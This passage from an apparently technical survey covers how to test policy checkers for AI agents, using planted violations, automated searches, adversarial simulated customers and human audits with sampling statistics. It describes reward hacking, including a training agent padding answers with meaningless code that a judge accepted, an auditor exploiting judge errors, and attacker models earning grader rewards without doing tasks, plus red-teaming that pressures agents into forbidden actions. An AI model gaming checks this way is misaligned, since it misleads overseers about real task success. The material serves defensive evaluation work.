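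A mutation score can depend as much on which mutants are counted as on the tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score of 26% for a set of tests when mutants in code that no test runs are counted, and 41% when they are left out. In a policy checker, mutants of a clause with no predicate are like mutants in code that no test runs. They should be counted, because the violations are real whether or not anyone wrote code to detect them.

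#### Finding out why a mutant survived

A software test can detect a fault only if the test runs the faulty code (reachability), the fault makes some value wrong (infection), and the wrong value affects a result that the test checks (propagation). *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) records which condition failed first for each undetected fault.

A developer can ask similar questions about a policy checker that misses a planted violation. A predicate may never run on the edited step because it guards a different tool, in which case the repair is to correct the list of guarded tools. It may run but not read the part of the record that changed, as when a program that reads only tool calls receives an altered message, and then it needs more evidence. Or it may read the right part but test too weak a condition, which then needs to be rewritten.

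#### Comparing each mutant with its original

Some predicates use a language model, which may reject a mutant for reasons unrelated to the planted violation. Mohammadi tested a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The planted faults changed neither text, so the judge couldn't have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the mutants in each of four fault types, and it flagged the originals just as often.

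Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the share of mutants flagged minus the share of their originals flagged. This difference was zero for the four fault types. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these mutants and none of 100 correct runs, but it still missed most of the invented promises.

A predicate written in ordinary code returns the same verdict every time, so step 1 already makes this comparison. If the checker passes the original and rejects the mutant, the edit or one of its effects during the replay caused the rejection.

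#### Adding harmless edits on purpose

A checker that rejects every trajectory has a perfect mutation score. Step 1 rules out such a checker by requiring it to pass the originals, but a checker could still accept only those exact trajectories and reject every other correct one. To detect this, the developer also needs edits that change the trajectory without breaking the policy. The developer can start with the six compliant mutants in the table, and any that the checker rejects are false alarms.

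Yin and colleagues included 1,344 valid variations of correct solutions in their test, such as a different wording or a different route to the same result. Checkers written by 19 language models rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records they analysed for nine of the models, at least 88% of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case for their task.

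One of these checkers was for a τ²-bench banking task. The model wrote a list of permitted tools but left out one that only looks up a customer's disputes. The policy allowed the lookup, and all nine valid solutions used it, so the checker rejected all nine. The model's own tests also left out the lookup.

Valid variations have to differ from each other in ways that matter to the checker. Mohammadi later wrote a rule for the required order of lookups. It rejected all 50 mutants that re-read the order instead of the policy and none of the correct runs, but the correct runs all followed the same script. The rule also flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that the original eight rules had passed. Some of those agents may have skipped a required lookup, or the rule may have been too strict. The scripted runs couldn't have revealed either problem.

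### Confirmed faults and fault families

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest studies of this kind, though its checker tests GPU kernels, which are short programs that run on a graphics processor. To decide whether a kernel written by a language model is correct, the KernelBench benchmark runs it on a few random inputs and compares the outputs with a reference, within a tolerance. Developers also use these verdicts as rewards for training.

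Du and colleagues started with correct kernels for 188 problems and used 124 rules to plant faults in them. They then removed every mutant they couldn't show to be faulty.

| Stage | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Generated | 10,303 |
| Compiled, and differed from the original and from each other | 8,253 |
| Failed on at least one valid input (the witness) | 7,384 |
| Rejected by the official check | 6,136 |

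The official check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 witnessed faults, or 16.9%. Including the mutants without a witness would raise the figure to 25.7%. The true rate could lie between the two, because failing to find a witness doesn't prove that a mutant is harmless. During the study, new inputs produced witnesses for 431 mutants that had survived every earlier input.

The miss rate varied enormously with the type of fault.

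| Fault family | Witnessed faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as plus changed to minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as how to break a tie | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% |

Precision faults make up less than 4% of the total, so they hardly affect the average. The check misses them because its tolerance is too loose for some problems. In one problem, the correct outputs average 0.0000025 and the check accepts any error up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Testing more random inputs of the same kind wouldn't help catch these faults.

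Researchers can also use mutants to compare proposed repairs. One stricter version of the benchmark detected 8.5 percentage points more of the faults. Du and colleagues attributed 4.0 points to its new inputs and 4.5 to its tighter tolerance, two effects that its developers had been unable to separate. Their reconstruction of a published method that tests kernels on much more extreme inputs detected 86.2% of the faults in a larger pool, but it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Two correct kernels can round their intermediate results differently, and very large inputs magnify the difference beyond the tolerance.

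A developer would make the equivalent mistake in a policy checker by tightening the predicate for clause 1 until it rejects every planted violation, without noticing that it now also rejects correct trajectories in which the customer says "go ahead" instead of "yes". The developer should therefore rerun the correct trajectories and the harmless edits after every repair.

Keeping some mutants out of the repair process also helps. Du and colleagues chose two test inputs per problem that together detected 98.0% of the witnessed faults. When they chose the inputs using only half of the mutants, those inputs detected 94.8% of the other half. The small loss suggests that the inputs detected general types of fault rather than particular mutants. A predicate adjusted to reject specific trajectories could do much worse on new ones.

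### Changes that nobody asked for

A correct agent makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. In program specifications, the requested result is called the postcondition, and the limit on other changes is called the frame condition. If a customer asks to move a flight to Tuesday, the postcondition is that the reservation shows the Tuesday flight. The frame condition is that the agent doesn't add a bag, charge the customer a second time or change another reservation.

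Abrich's audit compared how well checkers catch incomplete or incorrect work with how well they catch actions the task didn't request. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps, for example to send payment requests. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. Abrich planted violations by editing correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks and 39 WorkArena tasks. Some edits left out part of the work or changed a requested value, while others repeated the last write or filled in a form field that the task hadn't mentioned.

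| Planted error | Benchmark | Edited runs | Rejected | Passed, harmless or unconfirmed | Passed, confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Both checkers caught every confirmed omission and wrong value. Nine WorkArena runs with an omitted field passed, but the omission was harmless because the field already had the requested value by default. All 42 confirmed misses were unrequested changes.

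The AppWorld rejection rate again depends on which runs are counted. In 33 of the 48 runs, the repeated call added no further write, so Abrich had no evidence of an error. In the other 15 it did add one, and the checker rejected 9 of those, or 60%. Counting all 48 runs would have given 19%.

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results aren't an estimate of how often the checkers fail. The contrast between the two kinds of error also partly reflects where Abrich looked. The runs aren't independent. AppWorld builds three tasks from each template, and the six misses came from two templates. Across both benchmarks, variants of the same template nearly always got the same verdict for the same edit.

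#### Two loopholes and their repairs

In one AppWorld task, an agent has to ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill. The correct run sends three payment requests, and the edited run sends one of them twice. The checker matches new requests to the expected ones by recipient, so both copies match the same entry and the run passes. Abrich added a test that requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money, and a similar test for a task about queuing songs. With these tests, the checker rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

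Abrich also tried the repaired checker on 13 real agent runs that the original checker had passed, and it accepted all of them. In one of these runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked. Counting songs in the queue doesn't detect that, so the repair closes only the loophole it targets.

WorkArena checks for changes to other fields. A script in the web page sets a flag when one of them changes, but the flag usually disappears when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the checker once after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field. Calling it after every field caught extra fields that the agent filled in first and extra drop-down menus filled in last, but all eight runs that filled in an extra text or reference field last still earned full reward. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in all 12 cases tested. Policy predicates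 can fail in the same way if the evidence they need disappears before they run.

#### Comparing the whole outcome

A check of the complete final state, such as the database match in the τ-bench reward, can enforce a frame condition without listing every possible side effect. Abrich describes a study by Sun that planted 110 harmful changes in correct final states from three benchmarks, τ²-Bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox. The official checkers caught 100 of them. The ten they missed were all in ToolSandbox and changed something outside the task.

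The comparison needs an answer key, though, which a checker built only from policy predicates doesn't have. The comparison must also allow for fields that legitimately vary and tasks with several correct outcomes. Clause 1 can partly replace it, since the customer never confirmed the extra change, but only if the predicate matches each write to what the customer approved. A predicate that accepts any earlier "yes" would pass the duplicate.

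In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built long computer tasks in which they knew the correct value at every step, planted wrong values, and recorded what detected each one. Their results give an idea of how much comparing outcomes can add.

| What detected the wrong value | Runs |
|---|---|
| A check on a later step | 4,711 |
| The check on the final state | 823 |
| A comparison of the results with those of the correct run | 6,394 |
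| Nothing | 5,929 |
| Total | 17,857 |

Many of the 5,929 undetected values may have been harmless, because the final outputs and stored data in those runs matched the correct run's. They therefore shouldn't be read as a miss rate of 33%. The 6,394 runs in the third row are better evidence of weak checks, because their results were wrong and only the comparison showed it. The written checks detected the planted value in 46% of the runs where something detected it.

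Many of the original checks tested only whether the values in a run agreed with each other, so a run could be consistently wrong and still pass. Hu and colleagues replaced the values these checks relied on with the correct ones. Without this step and the comparison of outcomes, the median share of wrong values detected per task fell from 64% to zero. A refund predicate would have the same weakness if it compared the refund with the total the agent had calculated, so it should calculate the total from the order.

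### Whether planted violations resemble real ones

Research on ordinary software gives some support for using planted faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and the fixes for past high-priority faults. It found evidence that if developers had used mutation testing when they introduced those faults, they would have received a report of a surviving mutant, which could have prevented the fault. Earlier research summarised in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) found that carefully selected mutants can be a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. Faults planted by hand could make the tests look worse than they were.

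*Oracles That Cannot Fail* reports, however, that Papadakis and colleagues found only weak correlations between mutation scores and the detection of real faults once they controlled for the number of tests. Larger test sets tend to detect more mutants and more real faults, which can make the score look more informative than it is. None of this research concerns conversations, so it provides only indirect evidence about policy checkers.

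The studies of agents do show that some kinds of planted fault also occur naturally. *PolicyGuard* (2026) measured how often agents skip a required lookup before a write, the fault that the step-dropping operator imitates. Three agents working without a guard did so at rates from 14.7% to 33.8%. Agents also repeat writes. Of 249 AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the identical call, although all 29 failed the task and only 6 left a duplicate in the database.

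To test how realistic their fault types were, Du and colleagues had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 problems without showing it the list. Three kernels were wrong. One didn't compile, and the other two each had a fault from a family on the list, but two faults are too few to establish much.

Single edits are probably least realistic for mistakes that develop over a conversation. Hu and colleagues annotated 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents and attributed 57.3% of them to planning or perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year. In an existing dataset with injected errors, 71.2% were instead errors in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click. The real errors also took longer to show, becoming visible three or more steps after the agent made them in 78.1% of the failures. A customer-service agent that misreads a fare rule early on may explain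 the wrong rule, get the customer's agreement and then act on it consistently, a sequence that deleting one lookup from a correct conversation doesn't reproduce.

The mix of planted violations also differs from the mix that agents commit. Suppose 30% of violations in real trajectories break clause 1, 10% clause 3, 10% clause 5 and 50% clause 6. With the scores in the 40-mutant table, the expected detection rate is 0.3 × 100% + 0.1 × 86% + 0.1 × 100% + 0.5 × 0%, or about 49%, instead of 79%. A developer can make this correction after auditing a sample of real trajectories, but the correction assumes that the checker detects real violations of each clause as often as planted ones.

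That assumption can fail even for a clause with a perfect score. If the developer breaks clause 1 only by deleting every "yes" from the conversation, a predicate that accepts any earlier "yes" rejects all the mutants. The agent that Yu and colleagues studied usually broke their strict version of the clause by reusing one "yes" for several writes, and the same predicate would miss those violations. The developer needs a second operator that leaves an old confirmation in place and removes the new one.

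*Gaia2*, which presents a benchmark for agents in changing environments, tests its verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should either preserve or destroy their correctness, then checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. The paper acknowledges that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what agents do. An agent in training found a loophole that few people would have thought to plant. It filled its answer with meaningless code, which the language model inside the verifier accepted. *Gaia2* therefore also compares the verifier with human labels on 450 trajectories from real agents, where it agreed with 98% of them. Planting violations is still useful for finding specific gaps with little effort, but unlike an automated search, a fixed set of operators doesn't adapt to what the checker accepts.

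## Can automated search find violations that the checker misses?

In an automated search, a program generates customers and situations, runs a live agent through them, and looks for conversations in which the agent breaks the policy. Because the agent commits these violations itself, they can include mistakes that develop over several turns, which mutation operators rarely reproduce. A developer who plants a violation knows where it is and which clause it breaks, but after a search, a person or program still has to decide which conversations contain violations. The search can find only the violations that this judge recognises.

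### Building scenarios from clauses

You can usually tell from a clause what situation would test it. For example, clause 4 of the airline extract forbids compensation unless the customer asks for it. A customer who complains about a long delay but doesn't ask for anything would test this clause, because a helpful agent may offer a certificate anyway.

Hand-written tasks leave out many situations in which a customer wants something the policy forbids. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had two language models identify which clauses each of the 50 τ³-bench airline tasks challenges, meaning that the customer wants something the clause forbids. The share of clauses challenged by at least three tasks was 31% according to one model and 46% according to the other.

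Koren and colleagues also describe IntellAgent, a system that generates tasks from a policy. It builds a graph whose nodes are clauses and whose edges show how likely two clauses are to come up in the same conversation. It then picks a group of clauses by a random walk through the graph, writes a customer request that involves them, and creates matching database records. Tasks generated by the strongest models challenged 1.5 to 2.3 clauses each, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for τ³-bench. However, an agent that followed the policy would have failed some of the generated tasks, because their descriptions of the correct behaviour left out a required confirmation or included a forbidden action.

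Agents that handle each clause well can still fail when several apply at once. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, found that 47.6% of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one rule. They then generated 900 requests for 30 invented companies, each involving at least two rules, and wrote down in advance what a correct reply must include and avoid. Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests that involved one rule, but on 16% to 49% of requests that combined the same rules. Long requests were no harder than short ones, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers judged written replies, not tool calls.

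A generator can also test both sides of a clause's condition. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester that talks to an agent, extracts statements about what the agent will and won't do, and writes a test for each. It then varies the tests with instructions such as "omit one required input". If a bank must verify two identity details before raising a card limit, one test supplies both details and another supplies only one. One experiment had 11,466 possible pairs of statements and instructions but allowed only 400 attempts, so the tester learned from earlier attempts which instructions to prefer. The finished tests detected all eight planted faults in the airline domain and four of eight in retail. Because the tester starts from the agent's replies, it may never test a clause that the agent doesn't mention.

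Some generators are designed to cover tool use instead of the policy. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) samples plausible sequences of tool calls and writes a task around each one, which more than doubled the variety of tool combinations in τ²-bench. It scores these tasks only by the final database, so the gaps described earlier remain.

### Simulated customers who apply pressure

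Simulated customers are usually cooperative, but real customers may lie or insist. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, has 100 scenarios, about a third of which are adversarial. In one, a caller who has lost a bank card presses the agent to send a replacement without first freezing the old card.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave the simulated customer knowledge of the policy. One language model identifies the clauses that block a request, others plan what the customer should claim and avoid mentioning, and another talks to the agent. Against an agent based on GPT-4o, this customer obtained a forbidden action in 70.0% of airline attempts, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary simulated customer making the same requests. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the difference between the two customers is more informative than either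 rate.

The ordinary τ-bench answer keys weren't enough to score these attempts, because an agent can fail a task without doing what the attacker wanted. The researchers therefore ran an agent with no policy on each task, compared its actions with the answer key, and inspected every extra action by hand. This gave them 20 airline tasks with a known forbidden action. The scores don't depend on a policy checker, but they exclude violations that nobody identified in advance.

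Searches can save money by reusing the beginnings of conversations. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a search that saves the complete state before each customer message, picks a turn where a different message might change the outcome, and continues from there with a new message. With 12 conversations per task, replacing four full runs with such branches raised the number of failures found per 100,000 agent tokens from 13.6 to 16.2, but raised the number of tasks with at least one failure only from 78 to 81. A failure here means the benchmark gave no reward, so this search can't find violations that earn full reward either.

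### Training an automated auditor

Researchers can train a model to find violations instead of writing the customer's strategy themselves. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did this in SkyAssist, a simulated flight-booking service with 643 flights, four read tools and four write tools. SkyAssist's policy has 20 clauses, each with a predicate. Sixteen predicates are ordinary code. During training, the other four also used a judge to decide whether the agent had mentioned premium options, suggested a return flight, obtained confirmation before a write, or revealed internal pricing.

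The automated auditor is a model with 4 billion parameters that plays the customer. It sees only the conversation, while the predicates read the whole trajectory, including the tool calls. The agent has 30 billion parameters and doesn't change during training. After each turn, the automated auditor's reward is

r = r_violation + α × r_progress + β × r_novelty + γ × r_plausibility

The progress term rewards reaching new stages, such as a booking. The novelty term favours clauses that the automated auditor has seldom triggered, and the plausibility term penalises messages that don't sound like a customer's. The violation term adds up the severity (0.5, 1, 2 or 4) of each clause whose predicate reports a violation. The first report of a clause in a conversation earns full credit, the second earns half, and later ones earn nothing. Triggering a clause of severity 0.5 ten times therefore earns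 0.75, less than triggering a clause of severity 1 once.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues measured the share of the 20 clauses that, according to the predicates, the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations. They call this coverage, but it differs from clause coverage, which is 100% here because every clause has a predicate. They later replaced the four judge-based predicates with code and rescored the conversations.

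| Simulated customer | Clauses broken, original scoring | Clauses broken, all predicates in code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | | 5% |
| Fixed scripts by someone who knew what triggers each clause | | 55% |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 35% | 35% |
| The same model with example conversations | | 45% |
| Best trained automated auditors | 60% | 55% |
| Cooperative 30-billion-parameter customer | | 60% |

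Training clearly helped, since a small trained model exposed more clauses than a much larger untrained one. But a cooperative customer who simply tried to finish booking a trip did as well or slightly better. Each clause accounts for five percentage points, and repeated tests of the same trained model also differed by that much. The cooperative customer exposed its extra clause, which covers fare information the agent must disclose, by completing bookings.

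The trained models seldom made or changed a booking. In one evaluation, the agent made 461 searches, six holds, three bookings and no cancellations. Several predicates apply only to a booking or a change, so the lack of violations flagged by them is only weak evidence that the agent would obey those clauses.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues replaced the judge because it agreed poorly with human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases under the four judged clauses and disagreed on one. The judge matched their agreed labels in 39.6% of cases. It reported 159 violations, of which only 38 were correct, while the researchers found 42. None of its reports of a missing confirmation was correct.

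With one training method, the model learned to exploit these errors by producing conversations that the judge misread. The judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but the coded predicate verified none of them. An agent can exploit errors in its reward in the same way, but here the problem affected the model that was supposed to find violations.

The approach also worked on τ-bench, though less well. On ten clauses taken from the benchmark's policy document, training increased the number of clauses broken from two to three and the number of violations in 50 conversations from 13 to 29.

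### Why this search can't find a missing predicate

PROBE counts a clause as covered when its predicate reports a violation. The search can therefore find faults in the agent, but not clauses that the checker fails to enforce. Suppose a developer deleted SkyAssist's predicate for restricted destinations. The automated auditor would earn no violation reward for getting the agent to book a flight to one, and the results wouldn't list the booking as a violation. If the developer also dropped the clause from the total, the reported coverage could rise.

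PROBE searches for members of F, the set of trajectories that the checker rejects. F can include both real violations and false alarms, but by definition it excludes violations that the checker misses. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their automated auditor can learn only the failures that the predicates can detect.

Each confirmed report from the search shows that a predicate can fire on a violation by a real agent. But to find violations that the predicates miss, the search needs a way to judge what the policy forbids without relying on them.

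### Searching for disagreement

Differential testing runs two programs that should agree on the same inputs and looks for inputs where they disagree. For a policy checker, the second program can be a judge that reads the policy text, or a checker that another programmer wrote from the policy without seeing the first one. A trajectory that only the original checker passes may contain a violation it missed, and a rejection that only the original checker makes may be a false alarm. A person then reads the policy and decides which verdict is right.

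Suppose a programmer implements clause 4 as a predicate that allows a compensation certificate only if an earlier customer message contains "compensation", "refund" or "voucher". The search produces five conversations about a delayed flight, and in each the agent eventually issues a certificate.

| What happened before the certificate | Checker | Judge | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer only complained | Reject | Reject | Reject |
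| The customer asked whether her ticket was eligible for a refund, then complained about the delay | Pass | Reject | Reject |
| The customer asked what the airline would do to make up for the delay | Reject | Pass | Pass |
| The customer asked for a voucher early in a long conversation | Pass | Reject | Pass |
| The agent offered a voucher and the customer said she would like the voucher | Pass | Pass | Reject |

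A person reviews the second, third and fourth conversations and finds one missed violation, one false alarm and one mistake by the judge. The fifth is also a missed violation, because the customer asked only after the agent had made the offer. Both programs passed it, so the comparison doesn't flag it for review.

To search for such cases, a developer can reward the simulated customer when the checker and the judge disagree, instead of when the checker rejects. Reducing the credit for repeats, as PROBE does, would keep the search from finding the same disagreement repeatedly. But this reward will also steer the search toward the judge's mistakes, since they produce disagreements too.

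Even without that pressure, the judge may be wrong in most of its disagreements with the checker. Suppose the checker passes 1,000 trajectories, of which 20 break the policy. If the judge rejects 18 of those 20 and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 980, a person has to read 116 trajectories to find 18 missed violations. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a coded checker and a judge with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The checker matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge matched it on 95, so the checker was right in at least three quarters of their disagreements, and automatically accepting the judge's verdict would have made the checker worse.

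Yin and colleagues settled disagreements between their labels and the original checkers by checking the task requirements, but they note that matching verdicts can also both be wrong. The compiled and hand-written airline rules discussed earlier, for example, contain the same misreading of the basic-economy clause. Using a different model as a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *ARES* (2026), which searches for failures in a model and its learned reward together, a second judge agreed with the first on 98% of safe and 97% of unsafe labels. This shows that the labels aren't peculiar to one model, but both models could still share a misreading. *ARES* uses the first judge only to find failures, and trains the model on the repaired reward, not on that judge's verdicts.

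Comparing versions of a coded checker can also show which repair matters most. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares deliberately faulty checkers with stricter ones. The loosest checker for tool calls tested only whether the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 incorrect calls. Adding a test of the tool's name reduced this to 374, adding a test of the values in the fields reduced it to 187, and three further tests reduced it to zero. All 500 calls were incorrect, so the experiment didn't test whether the strictest version also rejects correct ones.

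Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration with a bank-support agent. A policy clause required verified authorisation before the agent read or changed certain customers' records. A program enforced the clause correctly for deposit accounts, but developers later added loans, investments and client records without connecting them to that program. A tracing table could have shown the clause as covered. Microsoft's tool used the clause to generate conversations about every service, and a judge compared the full trajectories with the written requirement, which exposed the gap. After the developers moved the rule to a point shared by all the services, the violation rate on the same 72 prompts fell from 8% to zero.

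### Repairing the checker and searching again

A repaired checker can still have other gaps, so the developer has to search again. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates this cycle of search and repair for programs that grade computer tasks. One model tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a second changes the checker to reject what the first did, and a third attempts the task honestly to make sure the checker still accepts correct work. The cycle repeats until the first model can't find a way to cheat or the budget runs out.

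On 77 command-line tasks, this reduced the success rate of a stronger attacking model from 39% to 17%. But the share of honest attempts that earned the reward fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, a new test compared the agent's calculations with a reference solution and rejected honest solutions that used a different but reasonable method.

The damage was worse on KernelBench, where the researchers saved time by checking each repair against one reference solution instead of having a model attempt the task. The final checker stopped every attack in their test but also rejected every honest attempt, because the repairs had disabled a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution didn't use. After the researchers relaxed two of the new restrictions, the checker accepted 92% to 98% of honest attempts and still stopped every attack.

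The same thing could happen with clause 4. The quickest way to fix the checker's error on the second conversation in the table is to delete "refund" from the list of words. The checker would then reject the certificate in that conversation, but it would also wrongly reject one for a customer who had asked for a partial refund because of the delay. A test with one correct conversation that contains the word "compensation" wouldn't reveal this false alarm.

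*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added stricter tests for each repair. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken a check or change what the task requires. The repaired checker must then accept every correct solution collected so far, and a fresh model must solve the task without hints. The table shows results on 102 tasks for Claude Opus 5, a strong model that could read the checker's code during the attacks.

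| Version of the checker | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate, protected environment | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| One repair based on up to 15 attacks, without the tests | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| One repair based on up to 15 attacks, with the tests | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| Repeated search and repair, with the tests | 91.2% | 63.1% |

The single untested repair stopped more attacks than the tested one, but only by rejecting many more honest attempts. Repeating the search gave a better result than either repair. Many gaps remained, though the attacker's success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when it couldn't read the code and had no hints. These attackers looked for ways to avoid doing a task rather than ways to break a clause while serving a customer, so the rates for a policy checker could be quite different.

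Microsoft found a similar trade-off when its bank agent gave in to pressure from customers. Stricter instructions and a separate classifier each eliminated the violations in 120 new test cases. But the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter instructions, compared with 27% both with the classifier and in its original form.

#### Keeping some violations out of the repair

As with mutants, some of the violations the search finds should stay hidden from whoever repairs the checker, along with some correct conversations to measure false alarms. Holding out whole types of situation is better than holding out random conversations. For clause 4, the repair could use conversations about delays, and the test could use ones about cancelled flights and lost bags.

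The final test should also use a different model to search. Zhong and colleagues ran a version of their cycle in which the attacking model couldn't read the checker's code and the tasks didn't share repairs. On KernelBench, the cycle ended after two rounds because that model found no more gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the repaired checker and succeeded in 61% of its attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

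## How should a checker be compared with human policy auditors?

Planting violations or searching for them can show what a checker can miss, but not how many violations it misses in ordinary conversations. To estimate that, people have to read a sample of trajectories against the policy and compare their verdicts with the checker's. A badly chosen sample or summary figure can make a mediocre checker look excellent.

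### What auditors can label

Auditors can label whole trajectories, single decisions such as writes, or the predicates themselves.

| What the auditor labels | What the labels estimate | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A whole trajectory | The detection rate and the rate of false alarms | Which step went wrong, unless the auditor notes it |
| A single write | The share of violating writes that the checker rejects | Steps the agent should have taken but didn't, and violations in messages |
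| A predicate, next to its clause | The share of predicates that are faithful | Clauses with no predicate, and how much each fault matters in practice |

Whole trajectories take the longest to read, but the detection rate used so far is defined on them. Rates for single writes can be quite different. If a checker catches half of all violating writes and its errors are independent, it will reject 75% of the trajectories that contain two violating writes, because catching either one is enough. In practice, an agent often repeats a mistake in a conversation and the checker misses it both times, so the true figure would probably lie between 50% and 75%.

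Labelling predicates requires no trajectories, so the result doesn't depend on which agent or customers the developer simulated. But it also doesn't show whether a fault matters. The Django checker is clearly wrong to accept "Fixed #123" as a past-tense verb, yet it matched a reader on 99.6% of the commits that agents wrote.

### A protocol for labelling trajectories

1. Draw one random sample from the trajectories the checker rejected and another from those it passed.
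2. Mix the two samples and hide the checker's verdicts.
3. For each clause, have the auditor record whether it didn't apply, the agent obeyed it, the agent broke it, or the record doesn't settle the question. The auditor should also note the message or tool call that supports the label.
4. Give each trajectory to two auditors, who work without seeing each other's labels.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements by going back to the record. This person should also review every violation that the auditors found among the passed trajectories.

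A conversation can reveal the checker's verdict to the auditor. For example, when the runtime gate built by Yu and colleagues blocks a call, the agent receives an error that names the rule and quotes its clause. To hide the verdict, the developer can remove such messages or use conversations from an agent that ran without the gate.

Labeling each clause separately also shows when the checker rejected a trajectory for one violation but missed another. With a single label per trajectory, the checker would get full credit.

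Tan and colleagues used similar labels in their study of agent skills. They didn't count an agent's statement that it followed an instruction as evidence that it had, unless the instruction was about the statement itself. An auditor of the airline agent should likewise look for the customer's own "yes" and not accept "as you confirmed" from the agent.

Letting auditors mark a case as undecided is useful for trajectories, though not necessarily for predicates. Dang and colleagues made their reviewers accept or reject each predicate and told them to reject any they couldn't decide on. The same default would be harmful for trajectories that the checker passed, because violations are so rare there that a few undecided cases counted as violations could outnumber the real ones.

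### Sampling by verdict

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 trajectories and the checker rejects 600. Auditors label 200 of the rejected trajectories and confirm a violation in 180 (90%). They also label 400 of the 9,400 passed trajectories and find a violation in 8 (2%). Applying these percentages to all the rejected and passed trajectories gives the following estimates.

| | Breaks the policy | Obeys the policy | Total |
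|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Checker passes | 188 | 9,212 | 9,400 |
| Total | 728 | 9,272 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 540/728, or 74%.

Each group needs to be scaled up separately, because each rejected trajectory in the sample represents 3 trajectories and each passed one represents 23.5. A developer who pooled the labels would count 180 violations caught and 8 missed, and report a detection rate of 96%.

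If the auditors had read only rejected trajectories, they would have learned that about 10% of the rejections are false alarms, but they couldn't have estimated the detection rate. Confirming 180 of 200 rejections is consistent with a detection rate of 100% if none of the passed trajectories break the policy, or 22% if a fifth of them do.

#### How precise the estimate is

Eight violations are not many, so the estimate is rough. A Wilson interval, which Yu and colleagues also use for their violation rates, works reasonably well for small shares. With an observed share p in a sample of n, its limits are

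(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 in 400, this gives 1.0% to 3.9%, or between 96 and 366 missed violations. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 85%. The rejected group adds very little uncertainty. Its interval runs from 85% to 93%, which would move the detection rate only between 73% and 75%.

If the developer only wants to estimate the detection rate, most of the labels should go to passed trajectories. Labeling 30 rejected and 570 passed trajectories, instead of 200 and 400, would reduce the standard error from 6.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The larger rejected sample is worth having if the developer also wants a good estimate of false alarms.

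A judge can improve the estimate further by helping to choose which trajectories auditors read. Suppose it flags 500 of the 9,400 passed trajectories, and those 500 contain 150 of the 188 missed violations. If auditors label 100 flagged trajectories and 300 unflagged ones, the standard error of the estimated number of missed violations falls from about 66 to about 40. Auditors still need to label some unflagged trajectories, because that group contains the violations that both the checker and the judge miss.

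If auditors find no violations in n passed trajectories, the upper 95% limit on the share of passed trajectories that contain violations is roughly 3/n. With 400 clean trajectories, the checker could still have missed about 70 violations. To support a claim that this checker detects at least 95% of violations, the auditors would need to read about 1,000 passed trajectories without finding a violation.

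### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many evaluations report how often the checker and the auditors agree instead of a detection rate. In the example, the checker and the auditors agree on 540 + 9,212 trajectories, or 97.5%, but a checker that passed every trajectory would still agree with them on 92.7%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

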